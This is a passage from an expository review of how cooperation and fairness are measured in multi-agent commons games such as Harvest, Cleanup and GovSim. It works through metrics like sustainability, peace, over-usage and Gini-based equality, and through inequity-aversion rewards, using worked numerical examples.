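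The *SocialJax* experiments give a different ranking. Guo and colleagues varied how much an agent valued another's reward relative to its own, in steps of a quarter, and looked for the smallest value that reached at least 95 per cent of the best return. Clean Up needed a half, in line with Willis and colleagues, but the open version of Harvest needed full sharing, far above the 40 per cent that Willis and colleagues reported. Part of the gap comes from the cut-off, since a value of three-quarters brought in 393 apples out of a possible 420, just under 95 per cent. The maps and the training also differed. Guo and colleagues leave a formal estimate of the self-interest level to later work.

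In Clean Up, agents that fully shared rewards collected 970 apples as a group, compared with 1,780 when agents valued one another's rewards at half their own. Guo and colleagues suggest that an agent rewarded for everybody's apples has difficulty learning which of its own actions helped, and can collect its share while others do the work. The fully sharing agents had no conflict of interest and still collected fewer apples, so a poor harvest is not in itself evidence that anyone defected.

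## Reading cooperation from group outcomes

Sorting policies into cooperating and defecting takes extra training runs and a good deal of judgement. Group outcomes are much easier to measure, because every run leaves a record of who took what and when, and a few lines of code turn that record into a score for the whole group. Researchers often cite such a score as evidence that their agents cooperated, so it helps to know what besides cooperation can raise it.

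In single-agent reinforcement learning, the return is the obvious measure of performance. Perolat and colleagues put one agent alone on a small map, and its return rose steadily until it had nearly learned the best possible harvesting route. An individual's return is much less informative when others share the map. For example, one of twelve agents might gather 60 apples in each of two episodes. In the first, the other eleven also gather 60 each. In the second, it guards a corner while the rest strip the map and get 10 each. The agent's return is the same in both episodes, but the group's total falls from 720 apples to 170. Returns can also fall while every agent is getting better at the game, because skilled harvesters finish off the apples sooner.

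Perolat and colleagues proposed efficiency, sustainability, peace and equality as measures for the group. Efficiency concerns the size of the harvest, sustainability its timing, and peace how much the agents fight over it. Equality, which is one minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' returns, concerns how the harvest is divided.

### Return, sustainability and peace

Efficiency in this sense is the collective return, the sum of all the agents' returns. Perolat and colleagues describe it first as the total of all rewards and then as the average per player, but their formula divides the total by the number of steps. Twelve agents who gather 50 apples each in 1,000 steps would score 600 as a total, 50 per player or 0.6 per step. The choice doesn't change the shape of a training curve, but it matters when comparing papers. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026), a study of reputation in Harvest, reports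 the average per agent.

Collective return can also combine the apples a group gathers with its losses from punishment. Each hit with the fining beam lowers the group's total reward by 51, so a group that gathers 600 apples and lands ten hits has a collective return of 90. A group that never fires but strips the map of apples early, gathering only 150, has a higher collective return of 150.

Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. For each agent *i*, *t*ᵢ is the mean of the step numbers at which it received a reward, and sustainability is the mean of *t*ᵢ over all the agents. If one agent eats at steps 100, 200 and 600 (mean 300) and another eats at steps 400 and 600 (mean 500), the pair's sustainability is 400. A group that harvests at a steady rate through a 1,000-step episode scores about 500, and one that harvests steadily but runs out of apples at step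 400 scores about 200.

This formula does not count the apples still on the map. A group that idles for 700 steps and then strips the orchard in the next 100 scores about 750, well above the steady harvesters, even if it gathers a fifth as much and leaves nothing to regrow. A high score may also reflect good planning, which only the size of the harvest can distinguish from idling. A group can gather more by letting apples accumulate and clearing the map just before the episode ends, as the best groups in Janssen's laboratory game could do.

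Another problem is that the averaging weights every agent equally, however little it eats. Suppose one agent eats 99 apples, at step 200 on average, and another eats a single apple at step 900. Sustainability is 550, although the average apple was eaten at about step 207. An agent that eats nothing has no *t*ᵢ, which is a problem in Cleanup, where an agent may spend the whole episode at the river.

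Peace is the average number of agents in play. An episode with *N* agents and *T* steps has *NT* agent-steps, and peace is the number of those not spent in time-out, divided by *T*. For example, twelve agents have 12,000 agent-steps in a 1,000-step episode. If the time-out beam hits 120 times and each hit removes its target for the full 25 steps, the group loses 3,000 agent-steps, and peace is 9,000 divided by 1,000, or nine agents.

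Peace depends on hits, so neither missed shots nor effective threats lower it. Once an agent has driven the others away from its patch and they no longer come near, it has nobody to shoot, and peace goes back up. In the fining version of the game, peace as defined here would stay at its maximum however much the agents fought, because nobody ever leaves the map.

### Collapse and recovery in 2017

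In their main experiment, Perolat and colleagues put twelve independent learners on a large open map, designed so that a lone agent could not remove all the apples but several together easily could. All twelve agents had the time-out beam. The researchers tracked the four measures over thousands of episodes, and the group went through three phases.

The first phase, called naivety, lasted until about episode 900. The agents began by moving at random and eating any apples they ran into. They ate slowly this way, so the apples stayed dense and regrew quickly, and collective return was close to its peak. The agents then learned to head for the denser patches. They also found no benefit in the beam and stopped using it, so peace rose. Sustainability was already falling as the agents became quicker, but apples remained plentiful to the end of each episode.

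The tragedy of the commons set in at around episode 900, when each of the twelve agents had learned to harvest as fast as it could and together they left the apples no time to recover. Sustainability and collective return both dropped, sustainability sharply. At the worst point, the agents gathered less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random. A video from this period shows no apples left on the map after about 500 steps, roughly halfway through the episode. The agents had become more skilled at harvesting rather than greedier in any psychological sense, since they had been rewarded for gathering apples from the start.

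The group began to recover around episode 1500, in a phase that Perolat and colleagues called maturity. When few apples are left, an agent that uses its beam to remove a rival for 25 steps has more apples for itself. Agents first learned to do this when apples were very scarce, then kept doing it as apples became more abundant. Peace fell steadily, while return and sustainability rose to slightly above their levels from before the collapse.

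Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to time-outs, which reduce the pressure on the apples. In a hypothetical group of twelve, if fighting kept four agents out of play at any moment, the orchard would have to feed only eight. The group solved its problem by reducing its number of active agents below what the map could support.

To check that the beam was responsible, the researchers trained another group without it. No agent could leave the game, so this group had perfect peace by construction. Yet its final sustainability was considerably lower than that of the group whose agents kept shooting one another with the beam, and its agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended.

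This control shows that having the beam mattered, but not how. The beam reduces the number of harvesters, and it also lets an agent guard an area. When Perolat and colleagues gave it to only one of the twelve agents, that agent kept a small territory to itself and harvested it sustainably, while the others depleted the rest of the map. A further control could remove agents at random for as many steps as the beam does, which would separate the effect of having fewer harvesters from the effect of guarding territory. In both explanations, no agent holds back for the sake of the others. Wu also concludes that sustainability in this experiment came from excluding competitors, not from voluntary restraint.

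Return and sustainability can both be high even when agents are constantly in conflict and show no restraint. A reader who saw only those two curves from the late episodes would probably conclude that the agents had learned to share.

### Does fighting always rescue the orchard?

Later experiments have not reliably reproduced the recovery. At the AI Safety Camp, a volunteer research programme, Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski rebuilt the game with ten agents and compared training with and without tagging. Tagging increased the total reward, as in 2017, but lowered sustainability. The two measures can move in opposite directions because sustainability depends on when agents eat their apples, not how many they eat. The project was small, and the researchers spent most of their time building the environment, so the result is limited evidence on its own.

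Wu's baseline fits the 2017 account less well. Its ten agents each had a time-out beam and were trained with the same family of algorithm, each rewarded for its own apples. Return peaked near 67 apples per agent early in training and then declined to about 50, while sustainability fell steadily from about 480 to 260. Wu reports no recovery, although training continued past 5,000 episodes. When introducing the game, Wu says that Harvest goes through the three phases, but the baseline appears to have gone through only two.

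Several differences between the set-ups could explain this. Wu's agents see five squares in each direction, whereas those of Perolat and colleagues see twenty squares ahead, and in Wu's version apples cannot regrow on a square where an agent is standing. The map and the number of agents also differ. We don't yet know which of these differences matter. For now, the recovery through fighting is best treated as a possible outcome of a commons game, not as a stage that learning agents are bound to reach.

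### Survival and efficiency at the lake

Language-model agents in GovSim make one decision a month instead of a thousand moves, so GovSim uses different measures. Piatti and colleagues start from survival time, the last month in which the stock is still above five tons. A group that empties the lake in its first month has a survival time of 1, and the maximum is 12. The survival rate is the share of runs that reach 12. A collapse in month eleven therefore lowers the rate as much as a collapse in month one. With five runs per model, the rate can only move in steps of 20 percentage points.

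Efficiency is the group's total catch as a share of the most it could take while keeping the lake full. Five fishers can together take 50 tons a month for twelve months, or 600 tons. A group that takes 360 tons has an efficiency of 60 per cent. The formula counts any catch above 600 tons as 100 per cent. Perolat and colleagues instead define efficiency as a plain total, with no ceiling and no reference to what the resource could have yielded.

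A group can have low efficiency because it fishes too little or because it destroys the stock. Five fishers who take six tons each a month for a year reach 60 per cent efficiency and leave the lake full. If they instead take ten tons each a month for five months and then clear the lake, they reach 58 per cent. Survival time distinguishes these two cases, but it cannot distinguish good management from excessive caution, since a group that never fished would also survive every run. In the fishery, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o both survived every run, but with efficiencies of about 91 and 59 per cent.

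### One fisher's catch against five fishers' limit

The last GovSim measure, over-usage, is meant to capture how often agents behave unsustainably. Piatti and colleagues describe it as the percentage of actions that exceed the sustainability threshold. Their formula counts every catch *r* by a single agent above that month's threshold, *f*, and divides the count by the number of agents times the number of months survived.

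But *f* is the limit for the whole group, which is 50 tons when the lake holds 100. If five fishers take 20 tons each, they destroy the lake in the first month, yet the formula gives an over-usage of zero because none of them took more than 50 tons. It also gives zero for a group whose members take ten tons each and can keep fishing indefinitely.

It also follows that over-usage cannot exceed 20 per cent. Only one fisher can take more than half of the lake in any month, so at most one catch in five can count. Yet Piatti and colleagues report averages above 20 per cent for ten of the thirteen models in their main results, so the published numbers must have come from some other calculation.

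Judging by their prompts, the researchers probably actually compared each catch with an equal share of the limit, which is ten tons when the lake is full. In one experiment, they warn the agents that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than *f*, and in the pollution version they set this figure at ten widgets each. So *f* is a group limit in the definitions and an individual limit in the prompts.

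But the results in the appendix don't fit this guess either. The five fishers played by Llama-2-70B emptied the lake in month one of every run, and their equality score was a perfect 100, so they took 20 tons each. The printed formula gives 0 per cent for these catches and the per-person comparison gives 100 per cent, but the reported figure is 59.72 per cent. Claude-3 Haiku's fishers also emptied the lake in month one every time. Each run therefore had only five catches, and any share of them has to be a multiple of 20 per cent. The reported figure is 35.71 per cent, with no variation between runs. That is five fourteenths, so the denominator may have included something other than catches.

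Piatti and colleagues' comparisons between conditions, such as their finding that agents who cannot talk overuse the resource more, may still be correct in direction if the same code produced the results for both conditions. However, the level of the score has no clear meaning, and other researchers have continued to use the measure. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) adopted it in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* and referred readers to the original paper for the formula. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports it, and combines the GovSim measures with weights that emphasise survival time, survival rate and low over-usage.

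*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapts GovSim to groups in which one agent has more power than the rest. It defines per-capita over-usage as the share of actions in which an agent takes more than *f* divided by the number of agents. This formula does measure what the name suggests, though Borah presents it as an extension for assigning responsibility, not as a correction. A total cannot show whether the king or the peasants are overharvesting, so Borah computes the score separately for each role. It was 8.9 per cent in groups of equals and as high as 100 per cent for dominant agents.

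Applied to the lake, the measures give these results for some invented groups of five fishers:

| Catches | Survival time | Efficiency | Over-usage as printed | Per-capita over-usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tons each, every month | 12 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 tons each, every month | 12 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 tons each for eleven months, then 20 | 12 | 100% | 0% | 8% |
| 10 tons each for five months, then 20 | 6 | 58% | 0% | 17% |
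| 11 tons each until the fish run out | 4 | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 tons each in month one | 1 | 17% | 0% | 100% |
| One takes 60 tons and four take 10 in month one | 1 | 17% | 20% | 20% |

The per-capita version is clearly better, but it counts how often fishers exceed their equal share and ignores by how much. If five fishers each exceed their share by one ton, the score is 100 per cent, yet the lake opens the next month with 90 tons. If one fisher takes 60 tons and the others take ten each, the stock collapses, but the score is only 20 per cent. The equal share is also a standard of fairness, so a fisher can exceed it without depleting the lake. If one fisher takes 14 tons and the others take five each, the lake refills completely, but the score is again 20 per cent.

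### Clearing the pool in the last round

The third group in the table empties the lake in December and still has a perfect survival time and efficiency, because neither measure covers what happens after the final harvest. This does no harm in GovSim, because the game is over, but it does in Borah's game, where four agents share a pool that starts at 120 dollars and doubles after each round, up to a maximum of 120 dollars. Each agent's payoff for a round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves behind. An agent that takes three dollars therefore gains 1 from taking them and loses 0.75 from its share of the remainder, a net gain of 0.25, while each of the other three loses 0.75.

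A group would earn the most, 1,440 over twelve rounds, by leaving the pool untouched. But Borah uses GovSim's efficiency measure, which rises with extraction up to the sustainable limit, in this case 720 dollars. A group can therefore score higher on efficiency while earning less. In groups of equals, GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B reached a perfect efficiency of 1.000 with total payoffs of about 925 and 920, while GPT-4o's groups earned more, about 1,052, with an efficiency of only 0.809.

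Llama's figure fits a group that kept to the limit for eleven rounds and then cleared the pool. Taking 60 dollars a round from a full pool earns the group 80, so eleven such rounds bring in 880. Taking all 120 dollars in the last round adds 40, for a total of 920. This is exactly the average that Borah reports, with no variation between runs and a survival rate of 100 per cent. Borah describes something similar in games with a king who moves last and may take everything that remains. In surviving runs with GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3, the king took very little in the early rounds and a large share only in the final one. Round-by-round catches are needed to tell whether such a king was restrained or merely waiting.

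### Reading the measures together

Several measures together can rule out explanations that each one alone leaves open. Wu's experiment is useful to compare with that of Perolat and colleagues because it also produced groups with high return and high sustainability, but in a different way. Wu's agents form opinions of the neighbours they can see and, in some conditions, share these opinions with others. An agent's reputation then adds a reward or penalty to its training. An agent damages its reputation by eating one of the last two apples in an observer's view or by shooting an agent in good standing.

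| Group | Return | Sustainability | Peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues, early training | Near its maximum | High, slowly falling | Rising |
| Perolat and colleagues, late training | Slightly above the early level | Slightly above the early level | Falling |
| Wu, no reputation | Falls from 67 to about 50 apples per agent | Falls from 480 to 260 | Lowest of Wu's conditions |
| Wu, with reputation | Above 110 apples per agent | Well above the baseline | Above the baseline |

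The late groups of 2017 and Wu's groups with reputation both did well on return and sustainability, but they differed on peace, which fell in the 2017 groups and was higher than the baseline in Wu's. Looking at several measures together can also reveal differences between runs of the same experiment. When Wu's agents did not share their opinions, they gathered similar numbers of apples in every run, but sustainability varied widely. The agents had used the orchard in quite different ways, which could not be seen from returns alone.

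The untrained agents in Perolat and colleagues' 2017 study are harder to classify. Their return was high, their apples lasted, and peace was rising, much as in Wu's groups with reputation. But they were not cooperating, because they hadn't yet learned to harvest. More outcome measures would not help much, since a group that cannot overharvest and a group that chooses not to may produce identical measurements. Perolat and colleagues could tell the difference only because they kept training, and the agents depleted the apples once they could harvest competently.

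Researchers can also record what an agent does when restraint means giving up an apple. Under Wu's rules for forming opinions, an agent gets a mark against it for eating one of the last two apples in view and a mark in its favour for standing next to one and leaving it. Dougherty and colleagues had earlier used a finer version, in which passing up an isolated apple counts for more than passing up one in a dense patch, because the isolated apple matters more for regrowth. Both teams fed these marks into a reputation system, but researchers could also report them as a separate measure. This would be closer to measuring restraint than any total or average time, but it would still be imperfect, because an agent that walks past the last apple after spotting a denser patch behind it earns the same mark as one that leaves the apple so that more can grow.

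## Fairness as an outcome and as a motive

Equality, the last of the four group measures that Perolat and colleagues proposed, depends only on how much each agent ends up with, so it does not measure whether any agent prefers an even division. Five agents that compete for every apple often collect similar amounts because they are equally fast and equally greedy. Agents that dislike having more than their neighbours may also collect similar amounts, and the two groups would then get the same score. Researchers have mostly studied the preference for even division by building it into the agents' rewards and seeing what changes.

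### How the equality score works

The score is based on the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality. To compute the coefficient, take the absolute difference between the returns of every ordered pair of agents, average it over all *N*² pairs, and divide by twice the average return. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the equality score:

*E* = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ|) / (2*N* Σᵢ *R*ᵢ)

Suppose four agents share 120 apples. If each has 30, every difference is zero and *E* is 1. If one agent has all 120, it differs by 120 from each of the other three. The double sum counts each of these pairs twice, so the top of the fraction is 6 × 120 = 720. The bottom is 2 × 4 × 120 = 960, so *E* is 1 − 720/960 = 0.25. In a group of *N* agents, a complete monopoly scores 1/*N*, which is 0.5 for two agents and about 0.08 for twelve.

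Some researchers remove this floor. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) replaces *N* in the denominator with *N* − 1, so a monopoly scores zero in a group of any size. When one agent in a pair takes everything, the pair's "equality" is therefore 0.5 in one paper and 0 in another.

| Returns of four agents | Total | Equality score | Worst-off agent |
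|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30, 30 | 120 | 1.00 | 30 |
| 60, 20, 20, 20 | 120 | 0.75 | 20 |
| 48, 36, 24, 12 | 120 | 0.75 | 12 |
| 40, 40, 40, 0 | 120 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 120, 0, 0, 0 | 120 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 | 1.00 | 10 |

The three divisions that score 0.75 are quite different. One has a rich agent, in another returns rise steadily from agent to agent, and the third leaves an agent with nothing. The last row shows that multiplying every return by the same number does not change the score, so a group that ruins its orchard and splits what little it gathered can get the same score as a group that thrives.

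Piatti and colleagues, who multiply the equality score by 100, report an average of 91.0 for Claude 3 Haiku across the lake, the pasture and the river, although its groups destroyed all three in the first month. Claude 3 Opus scored 91.4 and kept the resource alive in 46.7 per cent of its runs. The equality scores alone would not show this difference in survival.

The equality score responds more clearly when one agent behaves differently from the rest. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a fifth instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. Equality was 71.7 in these runs, compared with 94.4 in the ordinary ones. The newcomer's late arrival probably explains part of the drop, since even an agent that took exactly an equal share from month four onwards would end up with less than the others.

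### Scores below zero and above one

The range from 1/*N* to 1 holds only if no agent finishes with a negative return, and the fining beam can easily push an agent below zero. Suppose four agents each pick 30 apples, then the first fines the second and third once each. Each fine takes 1 from the first agent and 50 from its target. The returns are now 28, −20, −20 and 30, for a total of 18, and *E* is −1.75. If the first agent also fines the fourth, the returns are 27, −20, −20 and −20. The total is now −33, which makes the denominator negative, and *E* rises to about 2.07, roughly twice the score for perfect equality. If the total is zero, *E* is undefined.

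In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) had language models write programs for ten agents playing a version of Cleanup in which each cleaning shot reduces the agent's reward by 1. With one method of improving the programs, the group's total reward was positive, but the average equality score was −0.59 because some agents lost more by cleaning than they gained from apples. In another run, all ten agents cleaned and none ate. The group lost about 2,870 in total, but its equality score was a perfect 1.00.

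A simple remedy is to compute the score from the number of apples eaten, which can't be negative. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) does this for Cleanup. However, the score then leaves out reward lost to fines and cleaning, which also matters for fairness.

### Other standards of fairness

The maximin criterion, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, scores a division by the return of its worst-off member. The three tied divisions in the table score 20, 12 and 0, and the impoverished group with ten apples each scores below two groups that are less equal. Making the rich poorer does not by itself raise the score. But the score does not depend on how well anyone above the bottom does, so returns of 20, 20, 20 and 20 score the same as 200, 200, 200 and 20.

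Neither standard accounts for need. An apple gives a reward of 1 to whichever agent eats it, and no agent in these games needs more than another. If one of the GovSim fishers had a larger family to feed, a catch of ten tons each might no longer be fair, but it would still get a perfect equality score.

Effort matters most in Cleanup, where one agent may do the work and another eat the apples. Wei and colleagues measure effort separately from reward by applying the equality formula to the share of time each agent spends cleaning. A score of 0 means that one agent does all the cleaning. In a two-agent Cleanup whose cleaning beam failed half the time, pairs trained to maximise their combined reward scored 0 for equality of labour and only 0.06 for equality of reward, because one agent always cleaned and the other ate nearly all the apples. Pairs trained to dislike unequal rewards scored 0.60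 for reward but only 0.22 for labour. According to Wei and colleagues, these pairs reduced the inequality mainly by having the free-rider leave some apples for the cleaner, which made the cleaner better off but left the work unequally divided.

Whether turn-taking looks fair depends on the period over which it is judged. Two agents might swap jobs halfway through an episode, with one cleaning while the other eats. The division is completely unequal at any moment but even over the episode. If they swapped between episodes instead, one agent would get everything in each episode, and the turn-taking would be visible only across several episodes.

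### Walls and head starts

Perolat and colleagues used a longer record of this kind to find out whether the same agent kept collecting the most apples. They trained groups of twelve self-interested agents, all with the time-out beam, on four maps. The first had four walled regions of apples with one entrance each. The second had the same walls, but the apples in one region stood closer together, so they grew back faster. The third gave each region two more entrances, and the fourth had no interior walls.

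Returns were more unequal on maps where agents could more easily keep others out. On the maps with single entrances, the first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the rewards for a long time. Perolat and colleagues identified the most successful agent of the first 1,000 episodes and followed it through the rest of training. Its lead eventually disappeared when the four regions were equally productive, as the others learned to guard regions too, but they never caught up when one region was richer. On the maps with more entrances or no walls, learning first brought no lasting advantage.

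All twelve agents had the same abilities and the same selfish objective in every case, so the map determined the amount of inequality and luck determined which agent benefited. Agents with this objective divided the apples evenly on the open map but unevenly when they had a doorway to defend, so the even division doesn't show that they were fair-minded.

In the experiment described earlier, Perolat and colleagues created the advantage themselves by giving the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent used it to keep a small territory, which it harvested sustainably. Across repeated runs, it roamed over less ground than the others and collected more apples. An agent that can shut others out suffers the whole loss if it overharvests its patch, so it has a selfish reason to leave some apples unpicked. Single agents with a whole map to themselves had learned the same restraint.

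In Perolat and colleagues' simulation, the apples lasted best where one agent had in effect turned part of the commons into private property, at the expense of the eleven agents it kept out. They note that territories have also emerged in fisheries and in laboratory commons with human players. High sustainability with low equality is therefore a reason to check whether some agents are excluding others before concluding that any are showing restraint.

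### Guilt and envy as terms in a reward

Hughes and colleagues started from the other end, with agents that have a built-in dislike of inequality. They took the formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed it in 1999 to explain why people in laboratory games often give up money for the sake of a fairer result. A player's utility is its own payoff minus two penalties:

*U*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − [*α*/(*N* − 1)] Σⱼ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − [*β*/(*N* − 1)] Σⱼ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0)

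The first penalty grows with how far others are ahead of the player. Its weight *α* measures disadvantageous inequity aversion, which Hughes and colleagues loosely call envy. The second grows with how far the player is ahead of others, and its weight *β* measures advantageous inequity aversion, or guilt. Fehr and Schmidt argued that *α* is larger than *β* because most people mind being behind more than being ahead, though later evidence is mixed. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with *α* = 5 and *β* = 0.05. With these weights and returns of 60, 20, 20 and 20, the rich agent's utility is 60 − 2 = 58, and each other agent's is 20 − 66.7 = −46.7.

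The formula assumes that everybody is paid once, at the same time. In Harvest, one agent may eat an apple at step 10 and another at step 11, and a comparison made step by step would find inequality twice between agents that are doing equally well. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running scores that fade with time. Agent *i*'s running score at step *t* is

*e*ᵢ(*t*) = *γλe*ᵢ(*t* − 1) + *r*ᵢ(*t*)

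where *γ* is the discount factor and *λ* sets how quickly old rewards fade. The agent's reward for that step is *r*ᵢ(*t*) minus the same two penalties, with the running scores *e* in place of the payoffs. (The paper's version of the guilt term subtracts a neighbour's score from itself, an evident misprint.) Every agent can also see everyone else's running score at all times, so it knows who is ahead.

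This change makes both penalties much heavier than the weights suggest. If *γλ* is 0.95, an apple adds 1 to the running score at first, 0.95 a step later and so on, for a total of 20. An agent that stays ahead of everyone eventually loses 0.05 times this total, or 1, to guilt, which cancels the reward for eating the apple. In a group of five, an agent that is behind a neighbour loses 5/4 × 20 = 25 to envy for each further apple that neighbour eats. The agent loses only 1 by fining the neighbour, and the fine takes 50 off the neighbour's running score, more than enough to erase a lead of a few apples. An envious agent therefore has a strong reason to fine richer neighbours, although its reward has no term for overharvesting.

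### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested the two aversions, guilt and envy, separately in groups of five agents. Agents with neither aversion did badly in both Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, groups of guilty agents earned a large collective return, and two of the five agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. Envy brought no such improvement. In Harvest, guilt raised the return, the number of apples eaten and sustainability only slightly, while envy raised them much more.

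| Aversion | Cleanup | Harvest | How many agents need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt (being ahead) | Large improvement | Small improvement | Nearly all |
| Envy (being behind) | No improvement in cooperation | Large improvement, with heavy losses to fines | One in five is enough in Harvest |

In Cleanup, a guilty agent can reduce its discomfort most quickly by cleaning, because cleaning makes apples grow for the others. In Harvest, guilt is much less closely tied to overharvesting. An agent's lead over the others depends on which apples are within its reach, which changes quickly, so guilt is a poor guide to when it should harvest less.

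Envy curbs overharvesting through fines. An agent that strips a patch of apples gets ahead of its neighbours, and an envious neighbour fines it when and where it overharvests. A single envious agent among four selfish ones could police the whole group this way and keep the apples growing. In Cleanup, by contrast, a fine can make free-riding less attractive, but it doesn't teach the target to walk to the river and clean.

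Groups with envious agents ate many more apples than selfish groups, but policing by fines destroyed a large part of this gain because each hit reduced the group's total reward by 51. Hughes and colleagues compare this with laboratory experiments in which human groups also punish at great cost. Guilt caused no such losses, but selfish agents could easily exploit guilty ones by benefiting from their cleaning. Guilty agents succeeded only when nearly everyone in the group was guilty.

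A short calculation in the paper's supplement suggests why guilt promotes cooperation only when enough of the group already cooperates. In a large group, let a cooperator earn *c* over the next few steps and a defector the larger amount *d*. If a fraction *p* of the group cooperates, a defector earns (*d* − *c*)*p* more than the group's average. Guilt of weight *b* reduces its payoff to *d* − *b*(*d* − *c*)*p*, which is below *c* only when *bp* is greater than 1. With *b* = 2, for example, cooperating gives the higher short-term payoff once more than half the group cooperates. Hughes and colleagues argue that early training in Cleanup produces several cooperators, so guilt can then lead other agents to cooperate. In Harvest, the agents first learn to overharvest, so envious agents have defectors to fine.

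Hughes and colleagues also tested delayed penalties, giving guilty agents in Cleanup and envious agents in Harvest the same kind of signal at a later time. The benefit disappeared in both games. The agents were as averse to inequality as before, but the penalty came too long after the act that caused it for them to learn from it. The original groups therefore benefited partly from the timing of the penalties. Selfish agents find it hard to connect an apple eaten now with an empty orchard hundreds of steps later, and an immediate penalty for getting ahead, or an immediate fine, removes the need to make that connection.

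The improvement may not carry over to other set-ups. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of inequity-averse agents as a baseline for their own method. Both agents became regular cleaners in two of ten runs when the cleaning beam was unreliable, and in three of ten when it worked normally. In Harvest, the inequity-averse pair earned about 430 per episode, compared with 490 for a selfish pair, and both pairs had nearly emptied the map by the end. The Harvest comparison used a single random seed, and a pair is a very different setting from a group of five. The selfish pair also had an equality score of 0.99, the highest of the four methods, so agents in Harvest can split rewards evenly without being motivated by fairness.

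### Giving and taking in separate rooms

In Cleanup and Harvest, an agent may clean or fine another agent because it expects more apples later. Hughes and colleagues removed this possibility in three small games modelled on the dictator game. In the dictator game, a person decides how much of a sum to give to an anonymous stranger who cannot respond. Selfish people would give nothing, but most people give between 10 and 50 per cent.

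Two agents collect apples in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button. In the Dictate apples game, all the apples start in the left room, and the left agent can send everything it hasn't yet eaten to the right. In Give apples, the left room has twice as many apples as the right, and the left agent can add apples to the right room without losing any. In Take apples, the left room again has twice as many, and the right agent can remove all the apples that remain there but gets none of them.

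As expected, selfish agents showed no tendency to press the buttons. Guilty agents pressed significantly more often in Give apples, and also in Dictate apples, where giving could only reduce their own harvest. In Take apples, envious agents pressed the button and destroyed their richer partner's apples, although they gained none themselves. The same aversion that protected the orchard in Harvest can therefore also make an agent destroy food out of spite.

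This destruction raises the equality score. Suppose the left agent would have eaten 20 apples and the right agent 10, but the right agent presses the button when each has eaten 10. The score rises from 0.83 to 1, while the total eaten falls from 30 to 20. By the maximin criterion there is no improvement, because the worst-off agent eats 10 apples either way.

These games separate motive from strategy much better than Harvest does, because pressing the button earns no apples later. They don't show that learning agents come to care about fairness by themselves, since Hughes and colleagues wrote the aversion into the reward. They also leave open whether guilt of this kind has any moral significance.

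### Training for a fair result

A designer can also make fairness the goal of training for the whole group. The usual goal is to maximise the group's total return, regardless of how it is divided. Maximin instead maximises the return of the worst-off agent. Proportional fairness, which engineers first used to share out capacity in telecommunications networks, lies between the two. It maximises the sum of the logarithms of the agents' returns, or equivalently the product of the returns, so an extra apple counts for more when it goes to an agent that has few.

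The choice between these goals can reverse a ranking. Returns of 48, 36, 24 and 12 have a product of 497,664, and returns of 60, 20, 20 and 20 have a product of 480,000. The first division therefore ranks higher under proportional fairness, but the second ranks higher under maximin. Both have the same total and the same equality score.

Wei and colleagues borrow a formula from economics that covers all three goals with one parameter, *ρ*. With equal weights, it raises each return to the power *ρ*, averages the results and raises the average to the power 1/*ρ*. At *ρ* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *ρ* approaches zero, the formula ranks divisions by the product of the returns, and as *ρ* falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the smallest return. When Wei and colleagues lowered *ρ* from 1 to −0.2 in Cleanup, with the weight on the other agent's return fixed, reward and labour became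 more even but the total amount of cleaning hardly changed. Putting more weight on the other agent's return increased the cleaning. The best results came from combining this concern for the other agent with the preference for equality that a lower *ρ* expresses.

Xu and colleagues trained groups of seven agents in the SocialJax version of Clean Up, with either proportional fairness or total return as the shared goal. By the end of training, the groups with the proportional fairness goal ate about 120 apples per episode, compared with about 40 for the groups with the total return goal. In the total return groups, only two agents learned to harvest, while the rest cleaned or did nothing. The Gini coefficient in these groups was close to 0.8, which means an equality score of about 0.2, close to the minimum of one-seventh for seven agents.

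The agents aiming at the largest total got a smaller one because they failed to learn how to reach it. Guo and colleagues found the same difficulty with shared rewards in *SocialJax*. Xu and colleagues' method divides each agent's part of the learning signal by that agent's expected return, which weakens the signal from agents that already eat a lot and keeps those that eat little exploring. Even so, groups that fully shared the fair goal did worse than groups whose agents gave extra weight to their own returns.

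The experiment's episodes lasted only 100 steps, a tenth of the usual length, and Xu and colleagues consider seven agents too few to put much pressure on the apple supply. The method also requires positive returns because it takes their logarithms, so it cannot handle a game in which fines push an agent's return below zero.

Gallego compared total return with maximin in a quite different way. A coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, repeatedly revised the instructions, feedback and tools given to a second language model, which wrote a single program for all ten agents in Cleanup. The coding agent kept a revision if the resulting program scored better on the chosen goal. Each figure below is the average of two such runs, with the total given per 1,000-step episode:

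| Model writing the program | Goal | Total reward | Equality score | Worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total return | 3,200 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Maximin | 3,160 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Total return | 3,120 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Maximin | 2,570 | 0.91 | 179 |

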